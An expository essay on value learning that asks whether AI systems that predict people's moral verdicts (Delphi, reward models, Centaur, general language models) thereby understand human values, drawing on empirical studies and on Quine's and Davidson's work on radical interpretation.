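# Would predicting human value judgments amount to understanding human values?

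## What it means to predict, and to understand, a person's values

Value learning is the project of having an AI system infer what people care about from evidence such as their choices, ratings and remarks, instead of having programmers specify it by hand. Nobody has written a complete list of what people care about, and a system that pursues an incomplete one can do harm where the list has gaps. Part of the project has gone well, in that current language models usually give a sensible answer when asked whether most people would find a situation acceptable. But a system that always gave the right answer might understand human values, or it might only be very good at predicting what people say. Long before such systems existed, philosophers of language and economists argued over the related question of how far a person's words and choices settle what that person believes and wants.

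A value judgment, or verdict, is a person's expressed evaluation of an act, an outcome or a character, such as "that was wrong". A value is what the person cares about, and it should explain and justify their verdicts. A verdict predictor is a system that predicts the verdict a person or group would give on a described situation. It is easy in principle to check a prediction by asking those people about the situation and comparing their verdict with the predicted one. A value attribution is a claim that a person has certain values, for instance that they care more about safety than convenience. No single answer confirms it, because it is a claim about why they answer as they do and what would change their minds.

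Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar's *Beyond Verdicts* surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one graded the models on their verdicts, and fewer than half also asked for a justification.

### Prediction as the goal

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has made the best-known case for prediction as the right aim. *Human-Compatible AI* (Gardels) reprints the main passage from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Russell calls "putting in values" a mistake, because the values are so difficult to get exactly right and errors could be catastrophic. He argues that machines should instead learn to predict, for each person, "which life that person would prefer", and should treat those predictions as highly uncertain and incomplete. Nobody would then have to decide whose values go in. Each of the billions of people on Earth could have a separate predictive model, which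 Russell thinks is not much to ask when Facebook already keeps more than two billion individual profiles.

Russell uses "value" in the economist's sense, to mean roughly utility, a measure of how desirable anything is to someone, even a pizza. He would rather say "preferences" to keep morality out of it. Moral dilemmas hardly matter to his plan because, he argues, machines could settle most of them the wrong way without catastrophe for humanity.

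The view has an even stronger form. Suppose a system could predict what someone would say and do after any news, argument or change of fortune, including which of two lives they would choose after trying both. Anyone who says this system doesn't understand the person's values needs to explain what it has missed. If the missing thing would never show in what the person said or did, it is hard to see why an engineer should care about it.

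Russell's wording raises two difficulties. Nobody has ever chosen between two whole lives with both laid out in front of them, so a machine has no record of such choices to learn from. "Would prefer" also doesn't specify how well informed the person is, what mood they are in, or how long they have thought about the choice, and they may prefer different lives under different conditions.

Much of the field uses preferences without Russell's care over the word. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79 percent neither defined nor described values, and 82 percent used preferences as a stand-in. The sample probably overrepresents such papers, because the team followed citations from four well-known papers on training models with human feedback. The annotators also agreed only about 75 percent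 of the time on whether a paper defined value. Even with a generous allowance for these problems, readers of this literature will seldom find an explanation of what a value is.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call the general outlook "preferentist" and reject it. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, so a list of preferences leaves out the reasons and values that produced them.

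### Three things people call "human values"

In a 2023 forum post, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an average person. The post started a dispute over how much of the problem of specifying values this solved. One reader thought many participants meant different things by "human values". Some meant the answers people give when asked what their values are and what they would do in various situations. Others meant the result of an idealised process of deliberation, in which people come up with moral concepts and considerations that nobody has yet thought of. The reader judged that GPT-4 could already supply the first but was nowhere near supplying the second, and doubted that the second was coherent.

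A third meaning is the one people use when they explain each other's behaviour. If a neighbour says that someone voted against closing a bridge because they care more about their shortcut than about anyone's safety, "care" refers to something that caused the vote. That cause need not match what the voter would say on a questionnaire, or what they would endorse after a long talk with a safety engineer.

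In practice, the values people report can differ from the values their choices express. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave 47 Americans a standard values questionnaire and then more than a hundred everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts, in which each option expressed a different value. The participants' reported values and the values expressed in their choices correlated at only 0.41. For ten language models, the correlation was 0.32. Some of that gap is noise, because each profile covers just ten values and participants who met the same dilemma twice gave the same answer only 69 percent of the time. The "enacted" values were also inferred from answers on a screen rather than from real-life behavior. Even so, the result is a problem for inferring someone's values from either a questionnaire or their choices, because a weak correlation doesn't show which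 measure is the better guide.

The preferences that explain a person's conduct may also differ from those they would endorse on reflection. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that someone who has had a life of misfortune and few opportunities may come to want less, in the mistaken belief that this is all they can hope for. Even if this person's words and choices agreed perfectly, and a model could predict them all, it would be doubtful whether a machine should treat those modest wishes as what the person values. Gabriel therefore distinguishes the preferences that behaviour reveals from those a person would have if they were rational and informed, and both of these from the person's interests and from moral values. Gabriel concludes that, since people can be mistaken, learning from their existing choices cannot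 by itself make an AI system ethical.

### Understanding a value and adopting it

A con artist may know exactly what a victim cares about and use that knowledge against them. Understanding someone's values does not entail wanting to serve them, and Snoswell and colleagues treat understanding moral concepts and acting on that understanding as two distinct capabilities. Barnett quotes an analogy from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation: people do not give up contraception when they learn that natural selection favoured sex because it produces offspring.

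Huang and colleagues tried to measure something like this difference. They first asked four language models to pick the option that best fitted a named value, and the models were right 88.7 percent of the time on average. When they then told the models to answer as a person who strongly holds that value, accuracy fell modestly, by at most 6.6 percentage points. The second task arguably doesn't measure whether a model has adopted a value, though. Playing a devout traditionalist well shows that a model can work out what such a person would do, but not what the model would pursue without the instruction.

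"Understand" is ambiguous. In an interview with UAB Reporter (2026), the philosopher Joshua May distinguishes moral performance, which is producing appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. "You can perform well but not understand," May said. Understanding in the weakest useful sense requires less than moral competence. The system only has to attribute to a person the values that actually lie behind their verdicts, but it can fail to do even this while it predicts every verdict correctly.

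### The old footbridge

Suppose a town proposes to close an old footbridge and one resident objects. The resident approves of closure only if *p* × *H* is greater than *L*, where *p* is how likely they think the bridge is to collapse, *H* is the weight they give to the injuries a collapse would cause, and *L* is the weight they give to the convenience of keeping the bridge open. Two interpretations of the resident's views, with invented numbers, fit the objection equally well.

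| Reading | *p* | *H* | *L* | *p* × *H* | Verdict now | Verdict if convinced that *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects a collapse, cares little about injuries | 0.9 | 10 | 12 | 9 | oppose | oppose (9 against 12) |
| Cares a great deal about injuries, thinks the bridge sound | 0.2 | 50 | 12 | 10 | oppose | approve (45 against 12) |

A verdict predictor that has seen only the resident's present opinion can be perfectly accurate and still have no basis for telling whether the resident is callous or misinformed. The town needs to know which, because an engineer's report would persuade a misinformed resident but not a callous one. More prediction resolves this, because once the system can also forecast what the resident would say after reading the report, only one row of the table fits its forecasts.

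The formula assumes that the resident weighs injuries and convenience on a single scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that people always do so, and when they don't, no choice of *H* and *L* describes them correctly.

The same ambiguity arises in laboratory experiments. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, had people choose repeatedly between two ways of paying themselves and another player, and asked others to predict the choices. Their basic equation adds a person's own payoff and the other player's payoff, each with its own weight, then subtracts a penalty for being behind ("envy") and a penalty for being ahead ("guilt"). For example, a chooser might have two options: 4 for themselves and 1 for the other player, or 3 for themselves and 4 for the other. With a weight of 1 on their own payoff, a generous chooser who puts 0.5 on the other's payoff scores the options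 at 4.5 and 5. A chooser with no generosity, but a guilt penalty of 0.6 for each unit of lead, scores them at 2.2 and 3. Both pick the second option, but they would choose differently between 2 each and a split of 1 for the chooser and 5 for the other. The generous chooser would take the unequal split (3.5 against 3), and the guilty one would take the equal split (2 against 1).

Stanley and colleagues drew the payoffs at random from a wide range because narrow sets of choices make different motives look alike. They also warn of a problem that applies to any system that infers values. If the equation has no term for generosity, the fitting procedure will attribute generous behaviour to dislike of inequality, and the estimates can be stable but misleading. They compared 526 candidate equations to guard against this, since varied data helps only if the true motive is among the candidates.

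### What a full predictor would leave open

A full predictor is an idealised system that predicts every verdict and choice a person would make in every situation. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano used nearly the same idea to state what he called the easy goal inference problem, which is to find any reasonable approximation to what a human wants, given unlimited computing power and a table of what that human would do after any sequence of observations. The problem is "easy" because it removes every practical obstacle to prediction, but Christiano thought it was still wide open.

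The footbridge shows why. Suppose the resident was the misinformed one, with *p* at 0.2 and *H* at 50. A rival reading halves every probability and doubles the weight on injuries, so that *p* is 0.1 and *H* is 100. The product is 10 on both readings, and after the engineer's report it is 45 on both. The two readings agree on closure whatever else the resident learns. If the resident says they are now 90 percent sure of a collapse, then on the rival reading, "90 percent" expresses a confidence of 45 percent. This interpretation is silly, since it implies that someone who watches the bridge fall only half believes it. But it seems silly because we assume that people believe what they see and mean what they say, not because it gets any forecast about closure wrong. Betting behaviour doesn't remove the need for assumptions either. Economists have long recognised that a person's bets reveal their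 probabilities only if we assume that a given prize is worth the same to them however the world turns out.

Mistakes raise a similar problem. The resident might read the report, believe it, care about injuries and still say "oppose". The full predictor forecasts this correctly, but that does not settle whether the resident is attached to the old bridge, which would be a value, or is stubborn, which would be an error. Christiano argues that a perfectly accurate model yields a perfect mimic of the person, whereas helping them do better than they would alone requires knowing which parts of their behaviour to discard. A kind and sensible resident would even give the same verdicts as someone who wanted people hurt and always picked the option that served their own wishes worst. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that even a preference for simpler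 explanations does not rule out such possibilities.

Reflection does not resolve the difficulty. The full predictor forecasts what the resident would say after an hour with the engineer and what they would say after an hour with the society for preserving old bridges. If the two answers differ, both forecasts are still correct, so choosing the answer that reflects the resident's values requires a criterion other than accuracy.

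It matters whether such cases have a right answer that the evidence doesn't settle, or no right answer at all. In the first situation, which philosophers call underdetermination, the evidence fits several answers, one of which may still be true. The two rows of the footbridge table were underdetermined in this way before the engineer's report. In the second situation, called indeterminacy, no further fact makes one of the fitting answers the true one. The philosopher W. V. Quine held that translation is indeterminate. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* puts the thesis, alternative translations of a sentence are always available and nothing objective in the world can decide between them. Quine did not think the same of physics, although its theories can also go beyond the evidence. *The Asymmetry Between Quine's Indeterminacy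 of Translation Thesis and Underdetermination of Theory* (2003), a dissertation on the contrast, gives his usual formula, that there is a fact of the matter to physics but none to translation.

Values may well include cases of both kinds. There is probably a fact about how confident the resident is, even if their verdicts on closure never isolate it. Whether their opposition is attachment or stubbornness is more likely to have no answer, particularly if Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are right that people construct their preferences. Christiano suspected something similar about wants in general, and thought that the answer from a mature cognitive science might simply be "Your question wasn't well defined." It makes sense to look for other evidence when the problem is underdetermination, but if it is indeterminacy, the town will have to choose a reading however long it studies the resident.

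## How AI systems predict value judgments, and how well

Existing verdict predictors fall well short of the full predictor. Some learn from situations that people have labelled as right or wrong, and others from people's choices between two options. A general language model can also predict verdicts without special training. These systems' outputs mean different things, so their scores are hard to compare.

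### Learning from labelled verdicts

Delphi, a research system from the Allen Institute for AI, shows how the first method works. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) took a Google language model with 11 billion parameters, which had already had extra training on common-sense questions, and trained it on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations assembled from four existing datasets. A typical item pairs a description, such as "helping a friend spread fake news", with a label (good, bad or a matter of discretion) and a short phrase such as "it's bad". Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded answer more likely. The trained model can then produce a label and a phrase for a situation that nobody has labelled. Delphi's output is "it's wrong" for killing a bear, "it's okay" for killing a bear to save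 a child, and "it's wrong" for killing a bear to please a child.

People made fewer than 1.7 million judgments, because the team generated many items from others, for instance by negating a statement or turning it into a question. Delphi reached 86.9 percent accuracy when trained on 0.1 percent of the items and 93.2 percent when trained on all of them, so most of its skill presumably came from the model's earlier training.

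In the main test, crowdworkers accepted 92.8 percent of Delphi's answers to 1,000 new items. GPT-3 scored 60.2 percent, or 82.8 percent with examples in the prompt, and GPT-4 scored 79.5 percent without examples. The GPT models are now old, and Delphi had an advantage because the new items came from the same datasets as its training items. A harder test used 259 situations that the team built by adding context to simple actions. Delphi's verdicts always shifted in the same direction as people's, but by the same amount in only 74.5 percent of cases.

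### Learning from comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to rate either one. Companies that train chatbots therefore collect comparisons and use them to fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score, *r*. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

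If A and B have the same score, the formula predicts an even split. If A is one point ahead, it predicts that people will choose A 73 percent of the time, and if A is two points ahead, 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so comparisons determine only those differences. Adding 100 to every score would leave every prediction unchanged, so a score of 3 does not in itself mean that an answer is acceptable. Suppose a reward model has learned only from comparisons between different ways of closing the old footbridge. It can rank them, but it contains no information about whether the town should close the bridge at all. To learn that, it would need comparisons between closing the bridge and leaving it open.

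The formula treats disagreement between people as if it were indecision. If 60 percent of choices favour A over B, A's score is about 0.41 higher, whether every rater leans slightly towards A or 60 percent of raters are certain of A and 40 percent are certain of B. This problem exists even before any system tries to maximise the scores, which can bring out further errors.

A group may also have no consistent ranking. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split on every pair, although each pair splits two to one.

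Cycles seem to be less of a problem in one person's choices. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which people's choices, including moral ones, fitted consistent rankings once the analysis allowed for some randomness.

### Asking a general language model

The easiest method is to describe a situation to a general language model and ask how people would judge it. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. A researcher can read off the probability of "wrong" or let the model write out an answer. Including a few situations with human ratings in the prompt often improves the predictions.

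Larger models tend to come closer to people's judgments. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 75 model configurations with people on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. The distance between model and human preferences fell slowly, in proportion to model size raised to the power −0.10. A model with ten times as many parameters comes about a fifth closer to people, and halving the distance takes about a thousand times as many. Size explained only half of the variation in distance.

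Even small models do very well on clear cases. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) had people and models rate how morally good the actions described in 68 sentences were. The ratings from three open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters correlated with the average human rating at 0.91 to 0.98. However, the sentences described only 17 actions, including donating a kidney to a stranger and selling counterfeit cancer medication to desperate patients. A predictor could rate all of these correctly and still be poor at rating borderline cases.

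In studies of this kind, researchers usually ask the model for its own rating and compare it with people's ratings, rather than asking it to predict them. A model may have the information to predict what most people would say and still give a different rating, for example because its developer trained it to be cautious. Poor agreement may therefore understate how well the model would predict people's ratings if asked.

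### What an accuracy score measures

Suppose 60 of 100 people call an act wrong and 40 call it acceptable. A predictor that always outputs "wrong" matches the majority every time but matches individuals only 60 percent of the time. A predictor that outputs "wrong" at random 60 percent of the time reproduces the split but matches individuals even less often, at 52 percent (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). To match individuals more than 60 percent of the time, a system needs some information about who holds which view.

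Delphi's 92.8 percent is closer to a measure of agreement with the majority. Three crowdworkers voted on whether each answer was plausible, and the majority decided. If 80 percent of all crowdworkers would accept a given answer, a majority of three will accept it about 90 percent of the time. The score could therefore be this high even with considerable disagreement among crowdworkers. Workers may also find an answer plausible even if they would have answered differently.

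People's inconsistency limits how well any system can predict their individual judgments. In the study by Huang and colleagues, participants who saw the same dilemma twice gave the same answer 69 percent of the time. Someone equally consistent on every yes-or-no question would give their usual answer about 81 percent of the time (0.81² + 0.19² is roughly 0.69). A system that always predicted that usual answer would therefore be right 81 percent of the time, and could do better only by foreseeing the moods and stray thoughts that change the person's mind. The limit falls as low as 69 percent if the person always gives the same answer to some questions and answers the rest at random. So 80 percent accuracy may be close to the best possible for predicting one person's verdicts, though it would be mediocre for predicting those of a large and stable majority.

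Correlations can mislead in a different way, because they ignore the absolute level of the ratings and how far apart they are. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) compared five models with two samples of people, 125 in one and 742 in the other. The models and the people rated the character of a physician who either kept quiet about fraudulent billing or reported it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. In the version given to the smaller sample, each model's average ratings correlated with people's at between 0.90 and 0.95. But each correlation was based on only four averages, one for each of the physician's possible actions. The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, had a correlation of 0.92 even though it rated the physician almost the same for keeping quiet (4.09) as for going to a newspaper (4.08), on a scale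 from 1 to 6.

### Particular people and other cultures

Some researchers want to replace survey respondents with simulated ones. They describe a person in the prompt, perhaps by age, gender and occupation, and have the model answer the questionnaire as that person would. Wu and Dreher review earlier work on this method, which had mixed results. Models given long interviews with particular people could approximate those people's answers. But a comparison of 15 models with seven major social surveys found that the models' answers varied too little. Describing people only by demographic traits can also make members of a group seem more alike than they are.

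The whistleblowing study supports the same conclusion. Wu and Dreher gave each model 200 invented respondents for each version of the story. A difference of 15.7 years in the respondents' average age changed the models' ratings by at most 0.22 points, and usually by less than 0.10. The published human data did not include each participant's age, so nobody can say how large the change should have been.

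Accuracy also varies between cultures. The people who supplied Delphi's training judgments were mostly educated white Americans. Delphi labels greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek "normal" in France and "rude" in Vietnam, which shows some cultural knowledge. But it also labels eating with the left hand in India "normal", although many people there find this unclean and offensive. Later models may do better. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which GPT-4o's moral judgments agreed well with people's across several cultural contexts. Cultural bias can also affect tasks other than prediction. In *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson et al., 2026), a 2021 version of GPT-3 summarised documents from around the world and recast Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty.

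Better prediction would reduce errors about Indian table manners, but it would not remove prejudices that the raters hold. Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi on 8,094 statements assigning a human right to a group, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's output disagreed with 1.3 percent of them, most often when the statement was about poor people, homeless people, or people from countries such as North Korea. When the team changed "have" to "should have", the rate fell to 0.2 percent, so some of the original disagreements may have been descriptions of the world as it is.

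The team built a version of Delphi that also applied ten moral principles taken from the philosopher Bernard Gert, to correct errors of this kind and stranger ones, such as tolerating genocide if it creates jobs. This version did 3.7 percent better on hostile questions from the public and 2.0 percent worse on the ordinary test items. The team had to decide for itself that the gain justified the loss, because that decision could not be derived from the crowd's verdicts.

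### Centaur and its critics

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) introduces Centaur, an existing language model trained further to predict individual choices. The training data included more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. Most of these experiments concern learning and decision-making, and few concern morality. Centaur is still relevant to value learning because it is the closest thing so far to a general predictor of what people choose. The paper presents it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind.

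Critics doubt that good predictions make Centaur a model of human cognition. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) distinguishes two tasks. In the first, Centaur is given everything a participant has done so far and predicts the next choice. In the second, it does the whole experiment itself, and each of its choices affects what comes next. In an experiment where the rewarded option changes partway through, Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a model designed for the task, but its choices were much less like a person's when it did the experiment itself. In a card-sorting test that wasn't part of its training, it predicted worse than the specialised model, and when it did the sorting itself, it kept to outdated rules more often than people do. Having a continually updated record of a person's choices helps a great deal in predicting the next one, and a system that has to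 predict someone's judgment on a new kind of question doesn't have that help.

Some researchers, including Chiu, Lee and colleagues in *MoReBench* (2025), have tried to assess more than the final answer in moral tests, and some of Centaur's critics call for something similar in psychology. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not the data came from people. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers ran his own tests and found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from a human's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. A better model might avoid these failures of prediction, but the objection about mechanism would apply even to a model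 that predicted perfectly.

### Unfamiliar cases

A predictor can do well on familiar situations because it has seen the same or similar wording many times. Schröder and colleagues tested this with 30 moral scenarios from earlier studies. They changed a few words in each, sometimes only a single letter, to give it a different meaning. For example, someone who cut off a local elder's beard "to shame him" now did it "to shave him". The researchers analysed the answers of 374 people in the United States, who each rated either the original or the altered scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). They also put the same questions to four models, including Centaur.

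On the original scenarios, the models' ratings correlated with people's at between 0.97 and 0.99. On the altered ones, the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. People's average ratings moved by 2.20 points per scenario, GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42 and Centaur's by 1.25. Two of the scenarios show what went wrong:

| Scenario | People, original | People, altered | GPT-4o-mini, original | GPT-4o-mini, altered |
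|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him / to shave him | −2.94 | 0.48 | −3.90 | −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully / rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 | −1.35 | 3.86 | 3.81 |

People disagreed more about the altered scenarios. For the campaign to release rightfully convicted prisoners, the standard deviation of ratings was 2.93, so even a predictor that got the average exactly right would typically miss an individual's rating by about three points. This disagreement does not explain the drop in correlation, though, because nearly 190 people rated each version, which is enough for a fairly precise average.

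Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models generalise to similar text rather than similar meaning. Their evidence supports this for the four models they tested, which all use technology from 2024 or earlier. A current model would very likely distinguish "shaming" from "shaving". Confusing the two makes the prediction wrong, and better models may remove this kind of error.

What a system learns from one case depends on which other cases it treats as similar. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) had learning programs choose repeatedly among described actions and rewarded each choice based on human ratings. Programs learned faster, chose fewer harmful actions along the way and did better on actions they had not tried when their measure of similarity between actions was closer to people's. In the paper's example,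 a robot penalized for stealing candy should also avoid other acts that people would consider harmful for the same reason, without having to try each one.

### Correct verdicts on irrelevant grounds

A model's correct verdict may still depend on something irrelevant to the case. Researchers can test for this by changing only the irrelevant feature and checking whether the verdict changes. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers to moral dilemmas were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier claims about the models' moral judgments did not hold up.

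More recent models have similar trouble, at least when they answer without reasoning first. Wasson and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 and four other models pairs of wrongs, such as an act of disloyalty and an act of physical harm, and measured the probability that the model would call each one worse. They used six sets of wrongs, from more to less severe, and presented every pair in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices across the five models. In 36 of these, the model's more probable answers all fit a single ranking of the wrongs. Only 8 sets of choices, 6 of them from GPT-5.2, passed a stricter test in which the model had to favour the higher-ranked wrong with at least 90 percent probability each time. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

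Averaging each model's answers over all its sets hid most of this. In the averaged answers, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, and the four rankings were nearly identical. Physical harm ranked as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad, as they did for most people in an earlier study. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. Someone who saw only the averages would conclude that these models had a stable, human-like order of moral priorities, but that order did not appear in their individual choices.

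The models in this study had to answer immediately, and the researchers note that models may reach different conclusions when they can think first. Even so, the instability affects how to interpret a model's agreement with people. If a model rates harm as worse than disloyalty when harm comes first, and the reverse when disloyalty comes first, at least one of its answers will differ from that of a person whose judgment doesn't depend on the order. If the other answer matches that person's, it does so partly because of the order.

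Such effects are harder to interpret when people show them too. Wasson and colleagues point out that human moral choices can also reverse with framing and order. A system meant to predict people's verdicts should reproduce these reversals, even though order is morally irrelevant. *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (2026) reports that two small models' ratings of how wrong an act is depend on who the user is. This result is also hard to interpret. The dependence is an error if the rating should reflect what people in general think. If the rating should reflect what this particular user thinks, a good predictor needs some dependence on who the user is, although a stereotype about the user's group would be a poor basis for it.

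In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the instructions in Centaur's experiments with the sentence "Please choose option A." According to a summary by PixelMind AI, Centaur kept choosing the answers that had been correct in the original experiments. A person who could read the instruction would have picked option A. Centaur's original answers were good predictions, but they therefore depended partly on cues other than the instructions.

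A model may also give the right moral verdict while getting closely related judgments wrong, which a test of moral verdicts alone would not reveal. In the study by Cho and colleagues, grammatical errors had almost no effect on the three models' moral ratings. But when the researchers asked only about grammar, the moral content affected the answers. On a scale from −10 to +10, one model gave the perfectly grammatical sentence "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" a grammar score of −3.77. It gave 9.29 to a sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water. The human raters did not confuse morality with grammar in this way.

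The whistleblowing study found a similar gap in judgments about the motives behind an act, which are closer to values. People thought that a physician who reported the fraud was no more eager to help others than one who kept quiet, and somewhat more hostile towards colleagues. All five models rated the physician who reported it as more eager to help, by between 0.65 and 3.52 points. The models' verdicts, like people's, favoured the physician who reported the fraud, but their ratings of that physician's motives were more flattering. This doesn't show that the models reached their verdicts on irrelevant grounds, because the study did not examine how people or models arrived at their ratings. The gap is another failure of prediction, on a question that tests of verdicts leave out, and training on people's judgments about motives might correct it.

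### Testing for moral competence

In *Nature* in 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities, including Haas, Bridgers and Manzini, proposed ways to test whether a model's moral answers rest on relevant considerations. They warn of a "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates moral reasoning without understanding it. Since models are trained on most published dilemmas and the commentary on them, the team wants new cases that cannot have been in the training data. It also wants evaluators to vary many relevant and irrelevant details of each case. As UAB Reporter explains, lying to one's spouse is usually more acceptable if it is part of planning a surprise party, but not if it happens on a Tuesday. A competent model's verdict should change in the first case and stay the same in the second. This is stricter than measuring accuracy on a fixed list of dilemmas, because a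 model can get every verdict right and still respond to the wrong details. Passing every such test would still leave open whether the model understands morality.

Results so far depend heavily on the test cases. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, in *Discerning What Matters*, found that models generally did better than ordinary people on standard moral vignettes. On new scenarios that mixed morally relevant features with many irrelevant details, several models did worse than people at identifying which features were relevant.

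Chiu and colleagues' MoReBench instead grades the reasoning that leads to the verdict, which also requires judgment about what good reasoning should mention. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) re-examines the MoReBench data and argues that models are significantly more capable than researchers had believed. Most moral problems involve a vast number of considerations, and the people who wrote the marking schemes sometimes departed from their own guidelines, so a model can lose marks without reasoning badly. Wu and Dreher note a further problem, which is that a model's written explanation need not reflect the information that shaped its output.

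## Working out beliefs, values and meanings from what a person says and does

Language models that predict verdicts have already learned from human writing how people use words such as "wrong" and "acceptable". An interpreter without that advantage would have to work out a person's beliefs, values and meanings together, with none of the three known in advance. Philosophers call this radical interpretation. Hardly anyone has ever had to do it, but thinking about it is a good way to find out how much an interpreter can infer from people's words and actions alone, and where the interpreter has to add assumptions.

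Quine's version of the problem concerns a linguist trying to translate a language that no outsider knows. The linguist can try out a sentence in different circumstances and see whether the speakers assent or dissent. If they assent to "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past and dissent when there is no rabbit, "there's a rabbit" is a sensible first translation. But assent depends both on what the speakers take the sentence to mean and on what they believe (Rabinowicz 2002, *Preference Logic and Radical Interpretation*). A speaker who says "gavagai" at the sight of a hare may use the word for hares too, or may think that the hare is a rabbit. The linguist can defend almost any translation by attributing odd enough beliefs to the speakers. Quine's remedy was to limit how far the speakers' beliefs may differ from the linguist's own, a form of the principle of charity.

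### Why Davidson did not start with verdicts

The philosopher Donald Davidson extended the problem of interpretation to include values. In "Expressing Evaluations", first given as a lecture in 1984 and collected in *Problems of Rationality* (2004), he argued that an interpreter has to work out what a person means, believes and desires at the same time.

Davidson thought that we learn "relatively little" about people's values from their explicitly evaluative sentences, such as those about what is good, right or obligatory. People often express evaluations without such sentences. For example, someone shopping for a car with a like-minded friend can praise one by mentioning its rack and pinion steering. People can also commend an action without thinking it desirable. In general, the meaning of a sentence does not determine what a speaker is using it for. A farmer who says "This pig is fat" may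 be trying to sell the pig, and could say "Look how fat this pig is" for the same purpose.

He also thought that starting with evaluative sentences leads to bad theories. A person may accept the sentence "It would be good if poverty were eradicated", or may want the sentence "Poverty is eradicated" to be true. Philosophers who start with the first attitude tend either to treat desire as a special kind of belief or to deny that evaluative sentences have any cognitive content. Davidson started with the second, which allowed him to study belief and desire as two attitudes to the same descriptive sentences.

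This poses a difficulty for much of the work on verdict predictors, because the training data for a system such as Delphi consist largely of phrases like "it's wrong". But Davidson's claim was only about where interpretation should begin. He found it hard to see how wanting something and judging it desirable could diverge completely, so verdicts are still evidence about values. To use that evidence, an interpreter needs to know something about the speaker's beliefs and purposes.

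### From preferences to meanings

Davidson's procedure relies on inferring a person's beliefs from their choices once we know how much they value each outcome. In his example, a climber wants to see into the next valley. An easy mountain may or may not have the view, and a hard one certainly does. Suppose the easy climb is worth 1 with the view and 0 without it, and the hard climb is worth 0.5. The easy climb is then the better choice if the climber thinks the chance of a view is above 50 percent, so if they choose it, we can infer that they think a view is more likely than not. In work published in 1931, the philosopher Frank Ramsey had shown how to infer both probabilities and values from enough choices between gambles.

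Ramsey's method assumes the interpreter knows what the options are. A gamble has the form "A if C, B if not C", and an interpreter who doesn't share a person's language can't tell whether the person has understood the offer. Davidson therefore started from simpler facts of the form "this person would rather have sentence S true than sentence T", where the interpreter doesn't yet know what either sentence means. It isn't obvious how anyone could observe such a preference. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, ask how the interpreter could tell whether a person picks a sentence because they want it to be true or because they believe it is.

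To get from these preferences to beliefs, Davidson used a theory by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, which has no gambles in it. Jeffrey assigned each proposition a probability, P, and a utility, U, which measures how welcome the news would be that the proposition is true. If A and B can't both be true, the utility of "A or B" is an average weighted by probability:

U(A or B) = [P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

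Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, uses the example of a swim with friends to show how utilities depend on beliefs. The swim may or may not bring on cramp, so its utility is the average of the utilities of a swim with cramp and a swim without, weighted by how likely the person thinks each is. A swim with cramp may or may not end in drowning, so its utility is also a weighted average. In Bolker-Jeffrey theory every proposition can be divided further in this way, so every utility depends partly on beliefs about what might follow.

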